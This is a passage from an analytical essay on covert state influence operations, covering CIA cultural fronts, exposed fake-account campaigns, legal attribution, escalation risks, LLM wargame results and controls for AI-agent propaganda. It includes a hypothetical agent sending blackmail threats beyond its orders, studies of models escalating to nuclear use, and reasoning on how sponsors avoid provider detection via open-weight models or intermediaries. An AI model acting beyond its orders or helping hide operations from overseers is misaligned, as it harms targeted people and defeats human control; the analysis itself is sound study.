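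The CIA's history calls the result "one of the worst operational breakdowns in CIA history". Soviet propagandists took up the news almost at once, according to David Langbart, an archivist at the US National Archives. As Time's *Pandora's Cashbox* reported, Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, wrote that the CIA "did not act on its own initiative" and had followed national policy.

President Johnson had asked Katzenbach to lead a committee on what to do next. Its public report, which White House aide Cater forwarded to Johnson in late March (*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*), recommended that no federal agency give covert support to American educational or voluntary organisations. One reason was to protect the great majority of groups, which had never taken CIA money, from foreign suspicion. The committee allowed national security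 exceptions, but never for educational, philanthropic or cultural bodies. Johnson accepted the policy.

The CIA's director, Richard Helms, sat on the committee and agreed that most of the funding should end, but objected to announcing a complete ban. He thought nobody could find open funding for Radio Free Europe by the end of the year, so the CIA would have to break the new policy or "liquidate RFE entirely", according to an editors' note in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Katzenbach) to President Johnson*.

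According to the CIA's own history, few if any agency careers suffered from the exposure, and the well-known intellectuals who had worked with its main cultural front kept their reputations. That internal judgment fits less well for people further down, who had not known where the money came from. "The few who knew prostituted us all," a former officer of the student association complained in 1967. Congress did not create a lasting open substitute for the secret funding, the National Endowment for Democracy, until 1983.

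### The pro-Western accounts of 2022

In August 2022 the research company Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a report on fake accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Record reported that Meta and Twitter had removed the accounts and given the data to the researchers, who considered the campaign the most extensive covert pro-Western operation that open-source researchers had yet studied. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States.

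The report did not name a sponsor. In *U.S. Influence Operations*, DiResta and Perrino (2022) explain that the data also contained websites that openly declared their link to the American military. The fake accounts, some of which had AI-generated faces, promoted those websites, but the researchers could not show that the same people ran both. The declared sites seemed to continue a programme that a contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, had run until Congress cut its funding in 2014.

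Most of the covert accounts' posts got no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and fewer than one in five accounts in the whole data set, covert or declared, had at least 1,000 followers. DiResta and Perrino conclude that the operation was not worth the risk. Both object to such operations on principle, but the figures support their conclusion, although people can read a post without reacting to it.

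In response to the exposure, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, told the military commands to give a full account of their online psychological operations within weeks, according to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*. Officials in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon had complained about the methods. AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022) reports that a spokesman confirmed the review but would neither confirm nor deny that the military had run the accounts. In Cormac and Aldrich's terms, the operation was now visible but its sponsor still had not acknowledged it.

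A Pentagon audit also examined the anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines, which became public two years later. According to Reuters reporting quoted by Gizmodo, a person with direct knowledge said the audit faulted General Dynamics for "sloppy tradecraft" in hiding where the accounts came from, and found that commanders had too little control over their contractors. Better tradecraft would have kept the campaign secret for longer, but Filipinos would still have read the same posts about vaccines.

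Exposure harmed the sponsor far more in 1967 than in 2022. One likely reason is that the government's admission in 1967 confirmed, for one organisation, what had been only a rumour about many. But the CIA had also been paying American organisations, which made the matter a domestic scandal, whereas the accounts exposed in 2022 targeted foreigners.

### The model provider as a witness

The 1967 exposure started with a *Ramparts* source who had worked for one of the CIA's clients, and the 2022 exposure started with social media companies. A sponsor that replaces most of its writers and translators with an AI model has fewer employees who might object to the work and quit, or talk to a reporter as the *Ramparts* source did.

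In exchange, the sponsor lets the model provider see more of the operation than most employees would. A translator in a traditional operation knows only the articles they worked on, while a model provider may hold dated, searchable copies of the drafts, the campaign plan and the reports to superiors, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in several of the cases they disclosed.

A provider's records may still not show who ran an operation, because the person using an account may not be the person who pays for it. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's key to its AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If an operator did the same, the provider's records would be in the name of the key's owner.

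Investigators used to treat the sophistication of a hacking operation as a clue to who was behind it. Anthropic writes that it no longer indicates this, because lone individuals using AI can now do what once took a well-resourced state team. The same probably applies to propaganda. A campaign published in 20 languages used to suggest a government, but one person with a model can now produce it. This makes a state's claim that private enthusiasts did the work more believable.

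The provider also decides whom to tell. Anthropic says it shares what it learns with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In the American cases, the social media companies took their suspicions privately to the Pentagon well before any researcher published them. A model provider that caught an agency of its own government might do the same, and has an obvious incentive to, though there is no public example. This suggests that provider disclosures are a greater risk for foreign sponsors than for domestic ones.

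A sponsor can keep the AI provider from seeing its activity by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though social media companies still see the posts and web hosts still see the sites. The main risk of exposure then comes from the sponsor's own files. An agent's standing instructions and saved memory summarize the campaign, and the Emirati doctrine file named the officials who were to receive the work. Someone who stole such a folder could quickly learn what the *Ramparts* reporters had to piece together from years of tax forms. The most detailed material on GoLaxy and the Social Design Agency also came from leaked internal documents, and using a private model does not prevent such leaks.

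### A worked example of exposure

Suppose each person or company that knows about an operation has some chance of exposing it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The operation stays secret only if every one of them keeps quiet, so:

Chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first party's chance of exposing the operation that year, p₂ is the second party's, and so on up to pₙ. The example below uses invented numbers, with a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year for each member of staff and a 30 per cent chance for each model provider.

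| Who knows | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 staff | 63% | 99% |
| 5 staff and one provider | 33% | 87% |
| 5 staff and two providers | 53% | 98% |
| 5 staff and an open-weight model | 5% | 22% |

With these numbers, replacing 95 people with one provider roughly halves the yearly risk. Adding a second provider undoes most of the improvement. The large staff would be the safer choice only if the provider's own risk exceeded about 62 per cent a year. The open-weight model is much safer than either, which is the main reason to expect careful sponsors to use one.

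A sponsor might divide its work between two providers so that neither sees the whole campaign. This reduces the overall risk of exposure only if the yearly risk from each provider falls below about 16 per cent, roughly half what it was. Above that level, dividing the work makes exposure more likely.

In practice, the risks are correlated. Providers look for similar warning signs, so an operation that fools one is more likely to fool the other, and the true figure for two providers would lie between 33 and 53 per cent. The five remaining staff also know more than most of the hundred did, so a leak from any of them would do more damage. The table counts all exposures equally, although a provider may ban an account without publishing anything, or may publish its findings but name only a country.

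### Firms between the sponsor and the act

Sponsors can add distance by hiring a commercial firm, which may hire another. Investigators then have to prove each link before they can name the government. If they have an 80 per cent chance of proving any one link (again an invented number), they have a 64 per cent chance of proving two and a 51 per cent chance of proving three. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed operations that they traced to a company without being able to name its customer.

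But a firm also brings its own staff, who can talk. The operation above, with five staff and one provider, has a 33 per cent chance of exposure in a year. If there is one link to prove, the chance that somebody both exposes the operation and traces it to the sponsor is about 27 per cent. Adding a firm with 20 employees who know about the work raises the chance of exposure to about 46 per cent and adds a second link to prove. The chance of both exposure and tracing is then 29 per cent, so a sponsor that hired the firm for distance is slightly more likely to be identified. If only five of the firm's employees know, the chance of both falls to 23 per cent.

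AI should therefore make intermediaries more attractive, because it lets a very small firm do a lot of work. But the calculation depends on investigators having to prove each link separately, and a leaked contract or invoice can prove several at once.

### When a state answers for what its proxy does

Whether a state is legally responsible for an operation is a separate question from who ran it. Under international law, a state is responsible if the conduct counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owes. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in a series of articles. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as existing law. Three matter most for delegated operations.

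| Article | Who acts | When the conduct counts as the state's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state, such as a ministry, an army or an intelligence service | Always, if it acts in an official capacity |
| 7 | An organ, or a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | Even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys its instructions |
| 8 | A private person or group | If it in fact acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |

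A state answers for an official who disobeys orders, but not always for a contractor who does. The soldiers in Tampa who ran fake Filipino accounts were part of a state organ, so their posts would count as American conduct even if they had ignored their orders. To decide whether the posts of the contractors working beside them also counted, a court would have to examine what the Pentagon had told the contractors to do and how closely it had directed their work.

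The leading case on that second question is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the Contras' abuses American acts, which would have required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. It did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbours.

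The case also concerned a manual on psychological operations that the CIA had produced for the Contras. The court found that by distributing it, the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law, but it did not treat any acts the rebels may have committed after reading it as American ones. A doctrine file for an AI agent is only partly similar, because a rebel could ignore the manual and was legally a separate person who could be blamed. Software is not a separate legal person, so a court would look instead at whoever was running the agent.

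If a ministry runs the agent, attributing its conduct to the state is fairly simple, because the ministry is a state organ and the agent is its equipment. If a contractor runs it, the state can argue that the agent went beyond what anyone had ordered. The commission's commentary on Article 8 suggests asking whether the conduct was incidental to the task or clearly outside it. If an agent told to discredit a minister forged a letter, the forgery would probably fall within the task. If it broke into a hospital's computers while looking for material, the break-in probably would not, unless the state controlled the operation closely enough to be responsible anyway. Hiring a firm therefore gives a state more legal protection than using AI does.

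A model provider's records could help prove that a state controlled an influence operation. In the "No Bell" operation, OpenAI could see a manager's detailed edits to the drafts, which is the kind of direction a court would look for. But such records usually don't identify anyone above the operator's manager, and they would establish state control only if they also showed that the manager answered to a state.

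A state proven to have run an influence operation may still not have broken any rule of international law. The most relevant obligation is non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters that are for the other state to decide. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) describes a violation as requiring an intent to coerce, a coercive method and a state that is legally responsible for the act. Most propaganda tries to persuade or deceive people, and lawyers disagree about when deceiving voters amounts to coercing their country.

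National laws mostly reach the operators. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* cites a Kremlin-backed network of AI-generated American personas that the US Justice Department disrupted in July 2024. The department has pursued such networks one at a time under sanctions and money-laundering laws, and has charged foreign operatives under the foreign agent registration law. US election regulators have authority over candidates and their agents, but not over foreign states or private firms that run fake personas from abroad.

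### The defence that the AI acted by itself

A government whose agent caused a scandal might say that nobody ordered the agent's actions. Suppose a trade ministry tells an agent to build support for a port deal in a neighbouring country. The agent finds that local councillors change their votes when anonymous accounts threaten to publish their medical records, and it begins sending such threats, which no official wrote or approved.

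One view is that this changes nothing, because an agent is the state's instrument. The ministry chose to release it, gave it a goal and could have switched it off. The reasoning behind Article 7 supports this view. If states could escape responsibility by saying that an official had exceeded orders, they would always say so, and outsiders could rarely check what the orders had been. A state that runs an agent has even more control over the evidence, since it wrote the instructions and may hold the only copy of the logs. The commission's rules also contain no general requirement that a state intended the harm.

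Toma, by contrast, argues that rules based on intent leave a gap when software causes the damage. The article's main example is Kenya before its 2022 election, where Mozilla Foundation researchers found more than 130 TikTok videos containing hate speech and inflammatory material, with over 4 million views in total. TikTok's recommendation system had promoted the videos, and the researchers found no foreign government involved. Toma proposes a legal category for such cases based on their effects. The duties would fall on whoever develops, hosts or deploys the system, much as some environmental laws hold factories liable for unintended pollution.

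No state gave an order in any of Toma's examples, so they do not help a government that loaded a doctrine file into an agent and told it to destroy a political movement, and so supplied the intent itself. The port deal is a harder case. The threats would probably count as the ministry's own conduct, as the first view holds. But non-intervention may also require an intent to coerce, and the ministry could say it had only wanted to persuade. A court might infer intent if the ministry had read the logs and let the agent carry on. If nobody had read them, there would be a gap in legal responsibility, and the ministry would benefit from not looking. A rule based on whether the state had taken reasonable care would remove that benefit.

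Whether or not the defence holds up legally, a government that argues its agent acted alone has to admit that it was running the agent. It gives up the deniability that NSC 10/2 was meant to preserve in order to disown part of what the agent did. Governments have made similar trades by blaming a rogue department, although the Johnson administration declined to do so in 1967. Journalists would also have a confirmed case to work from, as they did after that year's admission, and could start asking what else the agent had published.

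A state might say that its agent had acted outside its control, and sometimes this would be true. Other governments would have little reason to believe it, since the best evidence would be logs that the accused state had selected. They might still accept it, because challenging it would create pressure to retaliate. Cormac and Aldrich describe Cold War rivals who went along with each other's fictions for that reason.

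## How an influence operation can escalate a conflict

An influence operation escalates a conflict when it leads a government to take a more hostile step than it otherwise would have, such as a threat, a blockade or an attack. This could happen in four ways:

- A government believes a false story and acts on it.
- A government discovers an operation and blames the wrong state.
- A government retaliates against the state that ran the operation.
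- Two automated campaigns respond to each other faster than officials can follow.

The clearest case involves a minister who believed a false story. Nobody has documented an escalating exchange between two automated campaigns.

### A government acts on a false story

On 23 December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, tweeted that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", as quoted by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. Asif was responding to an article on the website AWDnews, whose headline said Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. According to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016), the article attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer defence minister, and its first paragraph contradicted its headline.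 Israel's defence ministry said Ya'alon had never made the statement.

AWDnews was one of more than 70 websites in an operation based in Iran, according to Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*. Asif learned this only when Reuters contacted him. Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the sites.

AWDnews had about 12,000 visitors a month and published in English, French, Spanish and German, so its operators were probably not trying to reach a Pakistani minister. The minister's tweet led to nothing worse than an Israeli denial. Pakistan and Israel share no border and were not in a crisis. A fake threat from India during fighting in Kashmir would have seemed more believable, and officials would have had less time to check it.

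In June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, Asif dismissed false claims that Pakistan was taking a nuclear stand in support of Iran, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Pakistan Rejects Disinformation Surrounding Israel-Iran Escalation* (2025). These claims were easier for him to judge, because a defence minister knows his own country's nuclear policy but can only guess at Israel's.

The Gulf crisis of 2017 was far more serious, but it is less clear that the false story involved deceived any of the governments. On 24 May hackers posted remarks falsely attributed to Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website of the state news agency. The remarks expressed support for Iran, Israel, Hezbollah and Hamas, according to CFR's *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift*. Qatar disowned them, but Saudi and Emirati channels reported them widely. On 5 June Saudi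 Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and began a blockade that lasted until January 2021.

The quarrel had begun long before the hack. The same four states had withdrawn their ambassadors from Qatar in March 2014. In April 2017 Qatar angered Saudi Arabia and the Emirates by reportedly paying armed groups hundreds of millions of dollars in a deal to free hostages. In late June the four states issued 13 demands, which they could have made without the fake remarks. The demands included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base and reducing ties with Iran.

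According to a Washington Post report summarised by WGBH (2017), unnamed American intelligence officials said that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had orchestrated the hack of the Qatar News Agency (QNA), either directly or through a contractor. The UAE denied it (DW, *UAE denies Qatar media hack*, 2017). Qatar's Government Communications Office said in *Qatar regrets the involvement of the UAE in the hacking of QNA* that the report "unequivocally proves" that the crime took place, but a newspaper's anonymous sources cannot prove who was responsible.

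If the American officials were right, at least one of the four governments had planted the story and knew it was false. The story would then have been a pretext that perhaps helped win over hesitant allies. The blockade worked against one of its stated aims, since Qatar restored full diplomatic relations with Iran that August.

### A government blames the wrong state

There is no well-documented case of a government punishing one state for an influence operation that another had run, but some cases come close. After the Qatari hack, early American intelligence reportedly pointed to Russian hackers, and suspicion moved to the Emirates weeks later. Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador to protest the Indian Chronicles network, which promoted Indian interests but had held an event in Switzerland.

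The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel created more opportunities for this mistake. *Not From Tehran*, by the Indian fact-checking group DFRAC, found that people in Pakistan, Afghanistan, Bangladesh and elsewhere were running many of the X accounts that posed as Iranian media and military sources. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune carried a claim that India and Afghanistan were behind a similar effort. Both accusations blamed a rival of the accuser's country, and an account's location does not show who is paying for it.

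AI could make such mistakes more common. Creating a convincing Iranian persona used to require someone fluent in Persian, which limited how many groups could do it. Language models make it easier for a third country to pose as one side in a dispute.

### A government retaliates for the operation

Governments have punished the sponsors of influence operations, mostly through diplomatic and economic measures. In December 2016 the United States expelled 35 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions over interference in its election, which included hacking as well as propaganda.

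Clear cases of a government responding to an influence operation with force are harder to find. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025), a report on an AI-enabled operation against Iran's government, notes that Israeli air strikes hit Iran's national broadcaster in June 2025. But the broadcaster was openly part of the state, and the two countries were already at war, so the strikes are poor evidence that a covert campaign can provoke an attack.

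A government can also retaliate with its own influence operation. The American military's campaign against the Sinovac vaccine was partly a response to Chinese claims about Fort Detrick, and it targeted Filipinos, who had no part in that dispute.

The best-documented exchange between two such operations took place in the Central African Republic. In December 2020 Facebook removed three networks that targeted Africa and the Middle East, two of which had been fighting each other. Facebook's *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* (Gleicher and Agranovich, 2020) linked one of the two to people associated with the French military and the other to people associated with Yevgeny Prigozhin's earlier operations. It reported that Facebook's team had never before seen two campaigns engage with each other. *More-Troll Kombat*, Graphika and Stanford's analysis of the accounts,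 offers no evidence that French institutions were involved, so the exchange may not have been state retaliation.

The French network started in 2019 with posts about French and European contributions to peace in the region. That October, Facebook exposed several networks linked to Prigozhin. Within about three weeks, the French operators set up a fake group that claimed to fight fake news, and soon they were posting almost entirely about "Russian trolls". Early in 2020, the Russian side created more than 40 new accounts and pages, probably to replace those it had lost.

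The two sides then called each other fake, often correctly. A French persona named Martin Kossipé cited a page's Russian phone number as evidence against it. A Russian persona posted its own investigation, but the screenshots had Cyrillic timestamps. Both sides also accused people in neither network. Russian accounts repeatedly attacked Corbeau News, a local publication critical of Russia. The rivals also began sharing each other's posts and becoming Facebook friends, for reasons that Graphika and Stanford could not determine.

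Few Central Africans seem to have noticed. The French group against fake news had 34 followers, and posts by the two sides in the same local groups typically got one like or none. The Russian network's page about the country's president had 50,000 followers, though operators can inflate such numbers. Ben Nimmo, then at Graphika, told reporters that neither side had built a significant audience in the country, according to Daily Sabah. The accusations became more elaborate during 2020, until Facebook removed the accounts.

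### Two automated campaigns respond to each other

People ran both sides of the exchange in Africa. To see how automation might change such an exchange, suppose that each post by one campaign draws g replies from the other, and that each of those replies draws g more. Starting from a single post, the number of new posts after k rounds is:

New posts = gᵏ

If each post draws an average of 0.5 replies, the exchange soon dies out. If each draws two, a single post leads to 1,024 posts in the tenth round of replies alone. Teams of people who reply once a day would take ten days to get there, whereas agents that reply once a minute would take ten minutes. Officials could follow the human exchange as it developed, but most would not hear of the automated one until it was over.

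A real exchange would soon stop doubling, because platforms limit how often accounts can post and agents cost money to run. The effect of the agents' instructions on g matters more than the agents' speed. If both sides told their agents to answer every critic, the agents would keep arguing until one side ran out of money or lost its accounts.

Even a very large exchange of posts would escalate a conflict only if a government reacted to it. An official might, for example, mistake the posts for public anger or an invented claim for a leak. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* argues that AI agents could flood a crisis with competing stories faster than fact-checkers could respond, and could make one operator look like thousands of independent people. This is a forecast, and the essay gives no example of agents doing this in a crisis.

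### Language models in wargames

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how language models handle crises by having five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead invented countries in simulations that involved invasions and cyberattacks. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models took violent or nuclear actions only in rare cases. These models are now several generations old.

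In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The table shows how many times each model reached each level in 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice.

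| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's cases of all-out war were simulated accidents, in which the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one, as it occasionally did to players. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen drastic actions, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. None of the models ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession.

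Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of the six without. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 9,514 multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

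This figure is much lower than Payne's partly because Payne counted whole games. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with an independent 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in more than half of them.

Experiments in which a model plays a head of state are weak evidence about how a propaganda agent would behave. The simulated leader faces a military crisis and chooses from a list of options that includes nuclear weapons. A propaganda agent can publish posts and send messages, but someone in a government has to act on its output before it leads to a threat or an attack. The agent is also more likely to be instructed to gain attention or change opinions than to defeat a rival power. Even for national leaders, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human decision-makers or states. The experiments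 are more relevant to governments that ask models for advice in a crisis.

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Propaganda agents may be similarly inconsistent, in which case a sponsor would learn little from testing its agent's reaction to a provocation only once.

Payne's simulated accidents also put a player in a position like that of a state whose agent has acted outside its control. The player knew that its action had been changed by accident, but the opponent saw only the action.

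### The case that influence operations rarely escalate

Most of the research on this question concerns cyber operations. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Valeriano and Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 active rivalries between states involved cyber conflict from 2001 to 2011, and that the incidents were limited in scale and frequency. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. If people hesitate to use force in response to a damaging cyberattack, they would probably hesitate even more to use it in response to a fake news site.

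Some scholars argue that covert operations can relieve pressure to escalate. A leader under pressure to retaliate can order a hack or a smear campaign instead of an air strike, and the other side can ignore it because nobody has publicly admitted to it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) accepts that cyber operations can relieve pressure in ordinary times, but warns that they can become dangerous in an acute crisis, when leaders fear that an attack is coming.

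The cases above are consistent with that warning, but there are too few of them to test the theory. Asif's tweet and the exchange in the Central African Republic took place outside an acute international crisis and did not escalate further, whereas the Qatari hack happened during a quarrel that was already close to an open break.

Delegation weakens the argument that these operations offer a release, because that argument depends on leaders controlling how far an operation goes. If a proxy or an AI agent exceeds its orders, as some of Radio Free Europe's broadcasters did in 1956, a campaign that the sponsor meant as a mild alternative to force could become a provocation. Past operations rarely escalated, but in most of them people decided when to hold back, so that record may be a poor guide to operations in which agents decide.

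### Propaganda in the 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. The war that followed is a useful test because AI-made propaganda was widespread. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes fake videos of missile strikes, captured American soldiers and burning bases. In one campaign, 47 fake accounts got more than 40 million views for AI-made scenes of American casualties and grieving families. Researchers at the firm Cyabra thought hundreds of these videos had come from two or three prompts. A network called Storm-2035, which had been posting about topics like Scottish independence, switched to supporting Iran within 24 hours of the first strikes.

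Much of the propaganda was overt. Iranian diplomatic accounts posted AI-made memes under their own names and received nearly a billion views in 50 days, according to the think tank ISD. It is also uncertain who made the most popular videos. A representative of the group that produced a series of Lego-style animations told the BBC that the Iranian regime was a "customer", although the group called itself independent.

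There is no public evidence that any government took military action because it believed one of these fakes. On 1 March Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, and an AI-generated video showed the ship on fire. The American government could check on its own carrier, and President Trump publicly criticised the use of AI for disinformation. A government can verify a claim about its own forces far more easily than one about an enemy's intentions, so fake battlefield victories are probably less dangerous than fake threats like the one that deceived Asif.

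Fakes can still do harm in other ways. Much of the false content reached millions of people before anyone debunked it, according to The New York Times' *In an asymmetrical war, Iran seeks an edge with its information war*. During the 2025 war, a Hebrew-language account called Attack Alarm posed as an Israeli missile-warning service, which could have endangered people who relied on it. In 2026, some people dismissed genuine photographs of large pro-government crowds in Tehran as AI-generated, and an official who makes the same mistake could ignore a real warning.

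The war partly supports the view that influence operations rarely escalate conflicts. The main surge of propaganda came after the first strikes, and Recorded Future concluded that AI had made Iran's propaganda faster and more effective without changing the strategic logic of its approach to the war. Recorded Future sells information about such threats, so it has little reason to play down their importance. It describes Chinese and Russian networks spreading Iran's claims, but does not describe automated campaigns on opposing sides responding to each other.

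But nobody can say how the war would have gone without the propaganda. Countries already bombing each other have less room to escalate over a video, and an 88-day internet blackout that began in January hid much of what was happening inside Iran.

The idea that influence operations give states an outlet short of force fits this war less well, because Iran was publishing propaganda and firing missiles at the same time. Some of the propaganda did seem designed to make the other side stop fighting. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* analysed 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspicious Bluesky accounts during the war's first month. Posts that played on divisions over the war got an estimated 41 per cent more reposts than a baseline of other posts, while those that praised Iran's military and leaders got about 35 per cent fewer. CSIS could not definitively link the accounts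 to Iran. Polling found that 61 per cent of Americans disapproved of the war, but the study does not show how much the posts contributed to that.

The propaganda does not seem to have prevented diplomacy. EBU Spotlight's *'Slopaganda'* reports that Iranian embassies were still mocking Trump nearly seven weeks into the war, when there were signs that talks might restart. The United States and Iran reached a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, but it later collapsed. Recorded Future thought a collapse was very likely because the two countries had not resolved the underlying causes of the conflict.

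## Keeping delegated campaigns under control

Since the late 1940s, governments have tried to control covert propaganda through written guidance, review of the output, approval by senior officials and, later, reports to a legislature. They did not design these controls for a proxy that can publish thousands of items before anyone reads one.

### Written guidance and script review

Sponsors who use guidance tell a proxy what themes to stress and let it choose the wording. Radio Free Europe's managers worked this way in 1956. Under President Carter, the CIA did something similar with documents called "Perspectives", according to the State Department's history of covert action. The CIA drafted each one and judged whether the work was feasible, and the State Department assessed the diplomatic risks. CIA posts abroad then had to report periodically on what they had achieved.

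This procedure could catch a theme that conflicted with foreign policy before publication, but not a bad article on an approved theme. The reports of success came from the people doing the work.

Script review can catch a bad article if someone reads it before it goes out. Radio Free Europe graded its Hungarian scripts only after broadcasting them, so managers could use the grades to decide whom to retrain but not to prevent the damage.

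### Approval by officials and diplomats

From the mid-1950s a small committee of senior officials approved the CIA's major covert programmes. It approved 163 under President Kennedy and 142 under President Johnson up to February 1967. State Department objections changed or stopped some proposals.

The Church Committee estimated that the review committee had individually considered only 14 per cent of several thousand CIA projects since 1961. Until 1963 the CIA's director decided which projects to submit. Informal criteria then applied, including the risk of exposure and a cost threshold of $25,000. A cost threshold would work badly for AI, because a campaign that once needed a roomful of translators might now fall below it. The Church Committee also found that staff units inside the CIA could criticise a division's projects but could not block them.

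In 1969 the Nixon administration added a rule that ended any operation the committee had not reviewed within 12 months. This is probably the old control that would transfer best to AI agents, because software can enforce an expiry date without anyone's cooperation. The rule would still work only if the reviews were serious, and the committee came to do much of its business by courier and telephone rather than in meetings.

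Officials have also bypassed the approval process. In 1970 Nixon told the CIA's director to promote a coup in Chile without consulting the committee. The Pentagon used a secret 2019 order to bypass diplomats who objected to the anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines.

### Presidential findings and reports to Congress

Before 1974, Congress knew little about covert action. *Covert Operations Abroad* (Wise, 1974) described how the CIA worked under secret directives that most members of Congress could not see, and how its director could account for spending simply by certifying it. The approval committee also shielded the president. Richard Helms, a former CIA director, called it a "circuit-breaker" in testimony included in the Church Committee's *The President's Office*. A former White House official said the president was not told about some operations, though Henry Kissinger was almost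 certain that presidents had always approved them.

The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 allowed the CIA to spend money on a covert action only after the president had signed a "finding" that it was important to national security and had informed Congress. A 1980 law cut the number of committees entitled to a briefing to two, one in each chamber. It also let the president limit advance notice to eight senior members in extraordinary circumstances and made clear that Congress had no right to approve covert actions. Since 1991 the finding has had to be in writing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS*.

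A written finding makes an elected leader answerable for an operation, and drafting one forces officials to explain what they want. It is a much weaker guide to how a proxy will behave. By the late 1970s presidents were also signing "world-wide" findings that covered many lower-risk operations at once, probably including a good deal of propaganda.

The military is the bigger gap. The Defense Department contends that its "clandestine operations" are not covert action and need no finding. On that reading, the strictest American rule did not apply to the Philippine campaign. The Pentagon has an adviser on information operations. According to RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025), the adviser's job includes coordinating with the State Department and keeping foreign propaganda away from Americans. Even so, the Pentagon's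 2022 review followed an exposure by outsiders.

Findings do not cover private initiatives either. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America's next information war* describes an American company, Black Iceberg Holdings, that asked adult performers whose subscribers included North Korean soldiers to do things like open a full refrigerator on camera. Nobody had to tell Congress about this if no government ordered it.

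### The case for using AI agents

An AI agent lacks the private motives that led Yevgeny Prigozhin to rebel and a former employee of the National Student Association to talk to *Ramparts*. Its operator can also log every instruction it receives, page it reads and post it writes.

This would help most where the old controls were weakest. A committee like the one that looked at 14 per cent of projects could, in principle, search a complete record of all of them. A document like the CIA's "Perspectives" could serve as an agent's standing instructions, and a second model could check each post against it before publication.

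In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Yayboke argues that the United States should use AI agents offensively abroad. Yayboke thinks choosing whom to reach and when matters as much as the content. Some agents would find influential foreign websites and check one another's choices, and people would validate the list. Other agents would collect and filter material from those sites, summarise it for commanders and suggest when and where to release a message. They could also write the message.

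Yayboke's guardrails are a ban on domestic use, a ban on content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians, simulations of possible outcomes, and human control at several points. These are sensible but general, and the commentary does not explain who would check that operators follow them. The simulations would also have to predict how real people react, which is the weak point of most experiments with AI audiences. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI and so may have a commercial interest in the idea.

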